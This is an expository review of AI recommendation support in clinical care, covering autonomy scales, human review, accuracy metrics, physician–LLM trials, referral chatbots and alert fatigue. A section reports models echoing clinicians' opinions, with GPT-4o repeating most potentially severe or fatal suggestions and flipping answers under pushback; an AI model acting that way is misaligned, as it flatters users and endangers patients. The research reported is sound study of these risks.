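# AI recommendation support for clinicians: proposals, mismatch warnings and prioritised escalation under human review

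## What the role permits and where it comes from

Recommendation support is a limited role for artificial intelligence (AI) in clinical care. A system in this role may propose an alternative to a clinician's plan, point out a conflict in the record, rank cases so that urgent ones reach a senior colleague sooner, and draft text for clinicians. It may not put any of this into effect itself, and a person first reviews everything it shows or sends. Hospital software has checked prescriptions against fixed rules for decades. Large language models (LLMs) are a newer addition. They are trained on text and can read and write free text such as a doctor's notes, so they can comment on much more of a consultation than a rule about two drugs can.

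In an invented example, a man of 71 comes to a clinic with a painful knee, and the doctor starts to prescribe naproxen, an anti-inflammatory drug. The system flags a mismatch, meaning a conflict between two things in the record or plan. Last week's blood test put his kidney function at 38, on a scale where anything under 60 counts as reduced, and naproxen can harm kidneys that already work poorly. The system proposes paracetamol instead. Because his result was 61 in the spring, it also marks the case for escalation, which here means passing it to a senior doctor, and drafts a referral note to the kidney clinic. The doctor accepts the paracetamol, agrees that her senior colleague should look at the case, and rewrites two lines of the note because the man has already seen a kidney specialist elsewhere. This is the review step, in which a clinician with the authority to reject an output accepts,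 changes or rejects it. If she had closed the screen instead, nothing would have reached the pharmacy or the kidney clinic.

### Three levels of authority

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes three levels of authority for clinical AI, and a system moves up only as evidence about it accumulates. At the lowest level, monitoring and alerting, an AI assistant only compares a rule-based program's output with the patient's circumstances and flags whatever does not fit. The second level, validated recommendation support, is the role in the knee visit. At the highest level, limited direct operational participation, the system may do some of the work in clearly defined use cases, under human supervision. The paper gives no example of such a use case and stresses that even this level stops short of full autonomy.

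Recommendation support adds content about what to do next to monitoring, which already looks for discrepancies. A monitoring system could have flagged the naproxen against the kidney result, but it could not have named paracetamol, moved the man ahead of other patients or written to the kidney clinic. This addition can make errors more serious, because the doctor may simply accept a wrong proposal, whereas a false flag wastes a minute of her time. Unlike direct participation, recommendation support has no power to bring something about without a person.

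The wording of the scheme is loose in two places. The running text allows the system to propose "alternative formulations", which could mean only other ways of phrasing a recommendation, while the accompanying diagram uses "alternatives", which would include another drug. The wider reading seems better, since a system that could only rephrase recommendations would hardly need a level of its own. The text also requires only that output stay within a "reviewable" process, meaning that somebody could check it, whereas the diagram requires a human to review all outputs. This second discrepancy matters more, because without required review the role has no clear upper limit.

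Zabolotnii and colleagues require "sufficient confirmation of reliability" before a system takes on this role. They list quantities worth measuring but leave the acceptable values to later work. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that, under the association's non-binding guidance of October 2026, clinical authority should also be "earned through evidence" and then maintained through performance.

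The three-level scheme is untested. The paper is a conceptual preprint submitted to the engineering body IEEE for possible publication, and it reports no patient data. Much of its argument is that hospitals should not adopt uncalibrated AI systems, just as they do not adopt uncalibrated measuring instruments. That demand is reasonable, but it is not evidence that granting authority in these three steps makes care safer.

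### Four layers of machinery

Zabolotnii and colleagues also describe the four-layer system that would hold these levels of permission. The base is a deterministic core, a set of explicit clinical rules that gives the same output for the same input, so an auditor can trace any answer to a rule. The second layer is the AI assistant, which handles what rules handle badly, such as a patient's message mentioning that he has been taking his wife's tablets. It combines slow-changing facts (diagnoses, medicines, allergies) with recent events (new messages, alerts, changes in condition). The third layer is a hierarchy of models in which cheap ones sort documents by topic, mid-priced ones screen broadly for discrepancies, and the most capable ones judge only the ambiguous or risky cases. The last layer is people, who carry final accountability, correct recurring errors and adjust the limits of the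 system's authority.

The hierarchy exists because a mid-priced model that reports straight to people can overwhelm them with false alarms, and running the most expensive model on every document costs too much. But the design is hard to reconcile with the rule that a human reviews all outputs, because it is meant to keep most cases away from human reviewers. It follows the rule only if "outputs" means whatever comes out at the top of the hierarchy, and in that case nobody reviews what a cheaper model has filtered out.

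### Advice and prepared orders

In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, Liu and Liu set out a finer scale with five grades. A system at A0 only informs, and at A1 it advises. At A2 it prepares an action and carries it out once a person has confirmed it. At A3 it acts on authority that people have delegated to it, within set limits, and at A4 it manages care by itself and adapts as it goes. Liu and Liu grade a task and an action within a particular workflow rather than a product, so one piece of software can hold several grades at once. Displaying the man's kidney result would presumably be A0, and proposing paracetamol A1.

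Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. A system at A1 gives advice, and the clinician does all the work of acting on it. A system at A2 prepares something executable, which a person must release with authorisation that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the system executes without anyone authorising that particular case at the time.

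Recommendation support plainly ends at the delegation boundary, but whether it includes action enablement is harder to say. A system might write "consider paracetamol" beside the prescription. The doctor then opens the order form, finds the drug, and picks a dose and a frequency, and at any of those steps she may remember something missing from the record, such as the patient's heavy drinking. Alternatively, the system might open the form with the drug, dose and frequency already filled in, ready for her to sign. The clinical content is identical and a human reviews it either way. However, the pre-filled form is an executable action in Liu and Liu's sense, so it belongs at A2, and the doctor now only approves the order instead of composing it.

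The list from Zabolotnii and colleagues covers proposals and help with communication but does not mention orders, so a pre-filled order could be either a proposal in a convenient format or the beginning of direct participation. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for people who run academic medical centres, cites a product from the health-record company Epic that can already query clinical data and fill in sets of orders in advance.

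There is a decent case for moving from A1 to A2. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* that purely textual advice forces clinicians to turn it into orders and messages themselves, which adds work and invites transcription errors, such as a mistyped dose. Both grades therefore carry risk. At A2 the clinician checks orders and messages instead of writing them, so a hospital that makes the move needs reason to believe that its clinicians check well. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right grade permanently. Their article is a viewpoint, and its cases illustrate how to classify systems but do not show that any of them is reliable.

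### Where other scales disagree

Other authors divide the levels differently, mostly because they are ranking different things. Ye and colleagues, in a survey of ways to evaluate medical LLMs, rank systems by what the software acts on. At L2, their decision-support level, a system gives patient-specific recommendations but leaves the record alone. A system that drafts an order and queues it for sign-off is at L3, their top level, even though a clinician must still sign. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents for medical imaging, gives more weight to who takes the initiative and who decides. It places a system that pre-fills a report template at its lowest level, assisted autonomy, as long as a clinician confirms every decision. A report template is not a drug order, so the two surveys do not directly contradict each other, but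 the first would place a pre-filled order towards the top of its scale and the second towards the bottom.

The dental scale in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* is closer to Zhu and colleagues' position. It ranks systems mainly by how much authority to execute a clinician has delegated to them, so a very capable system can hold little authority while clinician approval remains mandatory. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* sorts tasks into tiers. Tier 0 contains work that physicians should not delegate, and tier 1 contains summaries and draft documentation, provided the result is easy to verify and "not directly action enabling". That proviso is close to Liu and Liu's boundary between advice and prepared action.

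The American Medical Association's billing codes use a different criterion, sorting AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous by how much of the clinical work the algorithm performs, as National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* explains. An algorithm could do nearly all of the analysis and still have no power to act on it. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), from PHTI, a US institute that assesses health technology, instead classifies tools by the degree of human oversight, with fully clinician-directed tools at one end.

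In practice, "level 2" on a product sheet means very little by itself. Ye and colleagues' L2 excludes prepared orders, Liu and Liu's A2 consists of them, and Zabolotnii and colleagues do not mention them in their middle level.

### Measuring whether outputs are right

Reliability has to be defined before anyone can confirm it, and four measures cover most of what it means. Suppose a clinic writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month, 20 of which conflict with something in the patient's record.

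- **Sensitivity** is the share of real problems that the system flags. If it flags 18 of the 20 conflicts, sensitivity is 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of problem-free cases that the system leaves unflagged. If it stays silent on 931 of the 980 sound prescriptions, specificity is 95%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flags that point to a real problem. The system has raised 67 flags, 18 of them correct, so the value is 27%.
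- **Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Of 100 outputs given 80% confidence, 80 should turn out right; if only 65 do, the system is overconfident by 15 points.

The 27% looks wrong beside two figures of 90% and above, but the arithmetic is sound. Conflicts are rare, so even a small error rate among the many good prescriptions produces more false flags than there are real problems to find. Writing *prevalence* for the share of cases that contain a real problem, the relation is:

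positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At a prevalence of 2%, the positive predictive value is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. In a clinic where a fifth of prescriptions contain a conflict, the same system with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of 82%. A vendor's figure from one hospital is therefore a poor guide to what reviewers will see in another.

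Calibration is independent of accuracy. A system that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to everything is perfectly calibrated but not much help. Calibration matters for recommendation support because stated confidence can determine which outputs a clinician sees and which ones the system holds back or escalates. Ye and colleagues prefer a system that handles a fifth of its tasks with 99% accuracy to one that handles four-fifths with 80%. Over 1,000 tasks, the selective system makes 2 errors and leaves 800 tasks for people to do, while the broader one makes 160 errors, with nothing to show which answers are wrong. The selective approach also depends on a confidence signal that tracks error, and Ye and colleagues report that the simplest signals available from LLMs track it only weakly.

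### Three cases at the boundary

Suppose that the order for paracetamol goes to the pharmacy at five o'clock unless the doctor objects. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, in which the system acts once the user approves at level 5, and the user has a set time to veto at level 6, as in this arrangement. The difference is decisive for recommendation support, because a doctor who is called to an emergency or never opens the screen lets the order through without seeing it. On Liu and Liu's scale the arrangement has crossed the delegation boundary, since nobody authorised the case. A rule requiring only that orders be "reviewable" would permit it, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter rule that someone must authorise each case. In an urgent case, acting by default is sometimes safer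 than delaying by default, but that is an argument for giving the system authority to act, and it needs the evidence appropriate to that authority.

The referral note is ready on the screen, and a clinician sends it with one click. Because the clinician takes the decisive step, the draft stays within the role, at least formally. Liu and Liu, however, require authorisation to be informed, and a click, though explicit and specific to one case, does not show that anybody read the note. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, argue that an interface's design, including how it presents confidence, can shift the authority that a user experiences, whatever the formal label. If the doctor can send the note before opening the text, her position is close to that of the doctor with a veto.

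A draft can fall outside the role because of the tool's settings or the person it addresses. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* notes that some inbox tools draft replies to patients and, in certain configurations, send them, so an administrator could move a product across the delegation boundary without changing the model. Zabolotnii and colleagues allow help with "provider-facing" communication, meaning text for clinicians. As written, that permission doesn't cover a reply to a patient, even when a clinician sends it.

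The case that the system leaves unflagged is the most awkward, because there is no output to review. If the system misses the kidney result, nobody reviews anything, yet the rule that a human reviews all outputs is still met. The effect of the miss depends on how the clinic treats unflagged prescriptions. If the doctor checks each prescription as carefully as she did before the software arrived, the man is as well off as he would have been without it. If she has come to rely on the flags, he is worse off. If the clinic sends only flagged prescriptions to its pharmacist, the system alone in effect approves the rest.

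Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) openly propose that arrangement in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*. An AI system would act autonomously on one subset of patients and support clinicians on the rest, under delegation criteria defined beforehand. A clinic that leaves unflagged cases unreviewed has delegated in the same way without writing the criteria down. It needs to know the system's sensitivity, but cannot measure it from the outputs its staff review, because those exclude the missed cases. In the invented clinic, the two missed conflicts are among 933 unflagged prescriptions and will be found only if somebody checks those too or a patient is harmed.

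## Proposing alternatives and preparing text for clinicians

To propose paracetamol in place of naproxen, the system in the knee visit has to read about the patient, work out what else the doctor could do, and show her the result in time to use it. Drafting a referral note takes the same steps but produces a longer output. Trials of doctors working with LLMs suggest that much of the value is lost between when the output appears on screen and when the doctor writes the plan.

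### What the system reads

Zabolotnii and colleagues want an AI assistant to combine slow-changing facts with recent events, but these go out of date at different speeds. A penicillin allergy recorded ten years ago still matters, while a kidney result from the spring may already be misleading. If the summary given to the model contains the man's spring value of 61 instead of last week's 38, he appears to be just above the threshold for reduced kidney function, and naproxen looks acceptable. The model has then reasoned correctly from an outdated value, and its wording would not show that the value was outdated.

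Adding everything in the record doesn't solve this, because the one result that matters may get lost among old notes and duplicates. Zabolotnii and colleagues instead recommend a bounded summary, in which the software replaces outdated values, removes repeats and keeps each kind of information only while it is relevant. They would trim chat histories in the same way. This is sensible engineering advice, but they offer no data to support it.

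The benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), expanded in a 2026 revision, contains 100 cases based on written questions from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford. For each case, specialists picked ten changes, such as an extra item of medical history, that altered the description but not the right advice. Every model did worse on the changed versions. Clinical tools that search guidelines and medical articles before answering were affected less than general-purpose LLMs. The cases are much shorter than a hospital record, so performance could fall further with real records.

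Sometimes the system lacks information it needs. In the knee visit, it drafted a referral to a kidney clinic because it had no record of the specialist the man had already seen elsewhere. Asking the doctor might have helped, but pruning would not have.

### What comes back, and when

A system can return a single recommendation, several options, the reasons for each, a list of missing information, or a combination of these. The diagnostic copilot that Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient and displays a changing list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. PreA, the chatbot that Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist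 care transitions*, interviews the patient before the consultation and gives the specialist one to three possible diagnoses, each with evidence for and against.

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, argue that a recommendation alone is often the least useful thing to show an expert, because she can only accept or reject it and such tools tend to be most accurate in straightforward cases, where she needs them least. Their alternatives include pointing out unusual features of a case and showing what colleagues did with similar patients. They observed six intensive care teams at work and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while considering complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians valued information that was relevant to their current decision and added to what they already knew. The study describes how physicians reasoned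 but does not establish whether patients would have done better.

The timing of advice also matters. The copilot's suggestions appear during the consultation and PreA's report arrives before it, while a chatbot answers when the doctor asks. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a recommendation may not influence an expert who has already made a decision. Earlier advice is more able to improve or worsen the plan, but it takes time to read. Consultations with the copilot lasted 35 seconds (10.7%) longer on average.

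### Physicians with a model at hand

Later studies often refer to a trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, they randomly assigned 50 US physicians, about half of them still in training, to use either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of differences compatible with the data) from −4 to 8.

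GPT-4 by itself scored 92%, based on only three runs through the six cases. It fairly clearly outscored the physicians who worked without it, but the size of its lead is much less certain, with an interval of 2 to 30 points.

A second trial by the same group, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, published in final form in 2025, asked 92 physicians how to manage patients rather than how to diagnose them. It used five cases and again compared GPT-4 plus ordinary resources with ordinary resources alone. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, reports that the GPT-4 group scored 6.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The two trials may not show that LLMs help more with treatment than with diagnosis, because the review warns that the contrast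 could equally come from the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used the model.

The copilot study used spoken consultations instead of written cases. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's public health service held 260 consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. Consultations were randomly assigned to take place with or without the copilot's suggestions. After each one, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. The first diagnosis listed was right in 57% and 47.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Unassisted doctors could not look anything up, so an ordinary reference book might have provided part of the gain. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

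The copilot's main suggestion was wrong in more than a third of consultations. When doctors could see a wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the copilot ran hidden in the background and was wrong, doctors reached the same wrong answer in 19 of 47 (40%). Calculated from the study's counts, agreement with correct suggestions was 82% when they were visible and 64% when they were hidden. Agreement was thus about 17 points higher when doctors saw the suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. If that pattern is real, doctors did not distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, and benefited only because more of them were right. However, the samples are small, and the effect for wrong suggestions was not statistically significant.

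Assistance appeared to help most in hard cases, by 44 points in the hardest quarter, and to do slight harm in the easiest. This result deserves some suspicion because Cusacovich and colleagues defined a hard case as one that unassisted doctors tended to get wrong, and there were only about three unassisted consultations per case (120 across 40 cases). If three doctors do badly on a case by chance, it counts as hard, and the assisted doctors look better by comparison even if the copilot contributed nothing. The investigators treat the finding as a hypothesis.

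All three studies used models from the GPT-4 family. In an April 2026 trial, Wu and colleagues gave physicians the much newer GPT-5.4. Each of 101 generalists wrote management plans for six of the Stanford-based cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window and two with any tool they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

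### How a strong model can add little

Consider 100 cases in which a doctor alone would be right 74 times and a model 92 times. The figures imitate the first Goh trial, although its scores were marks on a grading scheme and not counts of correct cases. Say that both are right in 71 cases, only the model in 21, only the doctor in 3 and neither in 5. If the doctor sees the model's answer and sometimes changes her mind, the number she gets right is:

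74 + (21 × share of the model's good corrections that she accepts) − (3 × share of its bad corrections that she accepts)

A doctor who always knew whether to believe her own judgement or the model's would score 95, better than either alone. One who always deferred to the model would score 92, and one who changed her mind in a tenth of the disagreements, regardless of who was right, would score about 76. The model's solo score determines how much the doctor could gain, but most of that gain depends on what she does when they disagree.

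It is less clear why physicians accept so few good corrections. They may ask poor questions, hold on to their first idea, or dismiss a correct suggestion because it contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review from October 2026, points out that the Goh trial tested none of these explanations. The comparison also somewhat favoured the model. Researchers had refined the prompt for the model-only runs, and the model received cases that clinicians had already summarised, whereas in practice a doctor must first get the history from the patient.

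The newer trial has better evidence here because Wu and colleagues examined the chat transcripts. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the physician then left out of the plan, so bad questions cannot be the whole explanation. On average, physicians exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the model, and those who wrote more messages did not score better. If they had included every recommendation the model gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's own.

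That last comparison probably exaggerates the loss. The scoring rewards complete plans, and a physician may leave out an item because she considers it obvious or because she isn't paid to write a thorough plan for an invented patient. She may also have had a reason to reject it. The transcripts don't show why physicians left good advice unused.

### Echoing the clinician's opinion

One response to the Goh result was to design the model to work better with doctors. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial of a customised GPT-4 with instructions to support collaboration on diagnosis. But when doctors and models collaborate, the model usually reads the doctor's opinion, and *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) shows that models tend to repeat that opinion.

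One study ran 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through eight models in 21 configurations, 20 times each. Each model first answered from the case alone, then again with a clinician's opinion attached and instructions to do its own analysis. In one version, the opinion came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. In the other, it omitted the correct diagnosis and suggested mistaken next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly take.

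After reading the expert's view, models shared at least three diagnoses with the expert in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8%. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 configurations improved. Some of this improvement must be copying, since the answer was in the text the models read, but Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning.

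The misleading opinion lowered the figure by 5.4 points on average, with losses ranging from 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o to practically none for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o repeated, in at least one run, 90% of the clinician's suggestions that reviewers had rated as potentially causing severe harm, and 78% of those rated as potentially fatal. For Gemini 3 Pro with its longest reasoning setting, the shares were 31% and 11%.

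In a further experiment, the clinician disputed the model's answer. GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 100% of runs and from a right diagnosis to a plausible wrong one in 97%, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the clinician is right. Versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering changed their answers too rarely. They accepted a wrong argument only 6% to 7% of the time, but accepted a correct one only about 27% of the time.

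Echoing is especially awkward for recommendation support, because a system has to read a plan before it can offer an alternative. But the system can form its own plan first. Lopez and colleagues advise clinicians who use compliant models to get the model's list of diagnoses before entering their own. In the knee visit, software could do this automatically by giving the model the man's symptoms and results, storing the plan it produces, and only then comparing that plan with the doctor's order for naproxen. Agreement between the two would then be some evidence for the order, because the model produced its plan without seeing it.

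Two remedies worked in part. Adding a statement that the clinician was unsure of her reasoning restored three models' ability to list the right diagnosis and kept the benefit of expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. The other remedy was to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all configurations, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also removed about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps.

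### Harm from what is left out

NOHARM, the benchmark behind the GPT-5.4 trial, counts missing advice as well as wrong advice. Wu and colleagues listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across the 100 cases, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A score of 3 or less means the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only when all three raters considered the potential harm severe.

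Across 20 LLMs and four clinical search tools, the share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A hypothetical doctor who did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems. Withholding advice can therefore cause harm too, but doing nothing is a weak baseline, because the alternative to an AI system is usually a doctor treating patients without one.

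Reviewers can catch wrong advice much more easily than missing advice. In one NOHARM case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. A reviewer who knows the guidance can reject the second answer because it states the dangerous step. If the answer had not mentioned the next dose, the reviewer would have had nothing to reject, and the same is true when the system fails to flag a conflict.

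The omission figures overstate the risk. The program that graded the answers was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. Wu and colleagues also stress that the danger depends on a clinician treating the answer as a complete consultation. In recommendation support, the doctor has her own plan, so the important omissions are those that she and the system both make, and a hospital can't determine these from the model's score.

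Asking for more complete answers improved the general-purpose LLMs but made the clinical search tools worse, possibly because those tools already contain their own instructions. Having a second model check the first reduced errors in some arrangements, mainly when a strong model made the final decision. Teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's models checked themselves, presumably because models from different companies miss different things.

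### Referral reports from a chatbot

PreA, a chatbot, is the best-tested example of prepared text. Many patients in China see a hospital specialist without first seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist starts with no information about them. In the trial by Tao and colleagues, patients at two hospitals in western China spent about three and a half minutes answering PreA's questions on a phone. PreA then wrote a report containing the patient's history and symptoms, possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment recommendations. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields. The investigators had randomly assigned the patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go without it.

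Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes after PreA and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading the report beforehand, so the net saving was a little over a minute per patient. Help from staff made no difference. Patients found communication easier, and specialists rated the report's value for coordinating care at 3.69 out of 5, against 1.73 in the control group. But the control group's report contained only the patient's age and sex, so the trial shows that a chatbot's report is better than almost no report and provides little evidence of how it compares with a nurse's notes or a good paper form.

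Tao and colleagues also looked for signs that specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of specialists who had seen a PreA report from those of specialists who had not. They take this as strong evidence against direct adoption, but it seems weaker than that. The specialists read the report on the patient's phone, to prevent copying, so the result may not apply to a draft in the record with an "accept" button. Two thirds of the reports agreed with the specialist's diagnosis, but this could mean either that both were right or that one had followed the other.

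Raters scored the PreA chatbot's diagnoses at 4.49 out of 5 and the specialists' at 2.49. The comparison excluded cases where the chatbot and specialist disagreed and included cases where the specialist had written nothing, which considerably favours the chatbot. None of the trial's primary outcomes measured whether diagnoses were correct or patients got better.

PreA's report fits the role that Zabolotnii and colleagues describe, since a clinician reads it before acting. The interview does not fit, because no clinician reviews the chatbot's questions before they appear on the patient's phone.

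Before the trial, Tao and colleagues also tried training the chatbot further on recordings of 515 local primary care consultations. After this training, the average rating of its diagnoses on 300 simulated patients fell from 4.67 to 2.47. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest necessary tests in 39%. The recordings came from short, hurried visits in which doctors often skipped diagnoses and tests, and the model had learned to do the same. A hospital that trains a drafting tool on its own notes similarly risks teaching it to repeat the omissions in those notes.

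## Highlighting mismatches in records and plans

Finding a mismatch means comparing two sources. In the knee visit, the system compared the plan (naproxen) with the record (a kidney result of 38). A note that calls a patient's anaemia resolved may conflict with this morning's blood count, and a report of a fracture in the left wrist may conflict with an X-ray of the right one. The AI assistant that Zabolotnii and colleagues describe could also catch cases where recent events make a rule's recommendation unsuitable. For example, the rules might recommend a higher dose of a blood pressure drug after three high readings, even though the patient reported in a message yesterday that she faints whenever she stands up.

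The comparison can show that two sources disagree, but not which one is wrong. The kidney result, for example, could belong to another patient. The comparison also misses errors that don't make the sources disagree. If a radiologist overlooks a nodule, the report's findings and conclusion will still agree, and only a second look at the image would catch the mistake.

### What rules catch and what needs a reader

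Fixed rules work well on data recorded in separate fields, such as drug, dose, age and allergy code, and a pharmacist can read and correct them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. Its rules come from package inserts, guidelines, expert consensus and past prescriptions. In 2024 the system checked about 2.56 million prescriptions and flagged 123,914 of them (4.8%), most often for a drug that did not suit the diagnosis, a wrong dose or frequency, or a wrong quantity.

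An alert can misfire when its rule uses the wrong field in the patient's record. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a suicide-risk alert that relied on diagnoses such as depression from the patient's general problem list instead of the diagnosis at admission. The alert could therefore go off for a patient admitted with a broken hip who had depression years ago.

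Rules also miss information that nobody has entered in a field. Suppose a patient's allergy field is empty, but an old letter mentions that she came out in hives after amoxicillin. An allergy rule would miss this. A keyword search might find the letter, but it would also return a letter about her mother's penicillin allergy. An LLM can usually distinguish the patient's own reaction from her mother's allergy.

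Detecting some mismatches requires both checking a structured field and reading the note's text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that two of three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, documented a physical examination in notes of telephone calls. A field probably records that the visit was a phone call, while the examination appears in the note's text.

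One way to build a hybrid is to have an LLM extract facts from text and pass them to rules. For example, it could add "amoxicillin: hives" to a list of suspected allergies, which the ordinary allergy rule then checks against prescriptions. Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC does something similar with directions for taking medicines. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model picks out components such as dose and frequency, which the system then assembles into complete directions. The final check remains traceable, but if the model extracts a fact wrongly, the rule will be applied to false information.

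Alternatively, simple software can raise the flags and an LLM can judge them. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a comparison on 898 radiology reports that had been flagged for confusing left and right. A commercial language tool was correct on only 36% of them. ATARI, a generative AI prototype, reached 97.4% accuracy from the text and 98.3% when it could also query the image. The comparison shows that the AI can discard false flags, but because it covered only flagged reports, it doesn't show how many left-right errors both tools miss.

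### A thousand plans

In this illustrative example, a clinic runs 1,000 treatment plans through a checker, and 30 of them contain a serious mismatch. The checker has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 24 of the 30 and misses 6. Its specificity is 90%, so it also wrongly flags 97 of the 970 sound plans. The table compares these results with those of the same checker at a specificity of 97%.

| | Specificity 90% | Specificity 97% |
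|---|---|---|
| Real problems flagged | 24 | 24 |
| False flags | 97 | 29 |
| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 45% |
| Real problems missed | 6 | 6 |
| Plans without a flag | 879 | 947 |

Raising specificity by seven points removes seven in ten of the false flags. This reduction is the main attraction of the model hierarchy that Zabolotnii and colleagues propose, and one of their suggested metrics is how far each tier reduces the false positives from the tier below. If a stronger model re-read the 121 flags in the first column and dismissed 68 of the false ones, the clinic's results would match the second column. But if the stronger model also dismissed 3 of the 24 real problems, the clinic would miss 9 instead of 6. The stronger model could not recover the original 6, because it would re-read only the flagged plans.

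### Alert fatigue and severity grades

At 90% specificity, a doctor sees four false flags for every correct one. This ratio leads to alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings unread after too many unhelpful ones. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, pooled studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

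An override rate of 80% may be appropriate. In the first column of the table, a doctor who reads every flag and rejects all 97 false ones has an override rate of 80% and corrects 24 serious mismatches. A colleague who dismisses four flags in five without reading them has the same override rate but corrects only about 5. To distinguish the two, someone has to judge whether the overrides were justified. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that studies which did this reported rates of inappropriate override from 3.2% to over 90%. The reasons clinicians enter for overriding, such as "Will monitor", are also of little help.

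There is some direct evidence that alert volume matters. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of nurses in UK hospitals, in which those receiving more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those receiving fewer than 10. However, busy shifts could explain both the alerts and the inattention, and the study relied partly on self-reports.

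Whether drug interaction alerts help patients is still unclear after decades of use. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients. Alerts changed prescribing modestly. The odds of the adverse interactions targeted by the alerts were 14% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 44% lower to 34% higher, so a useful benefit and some harm both remain possible.

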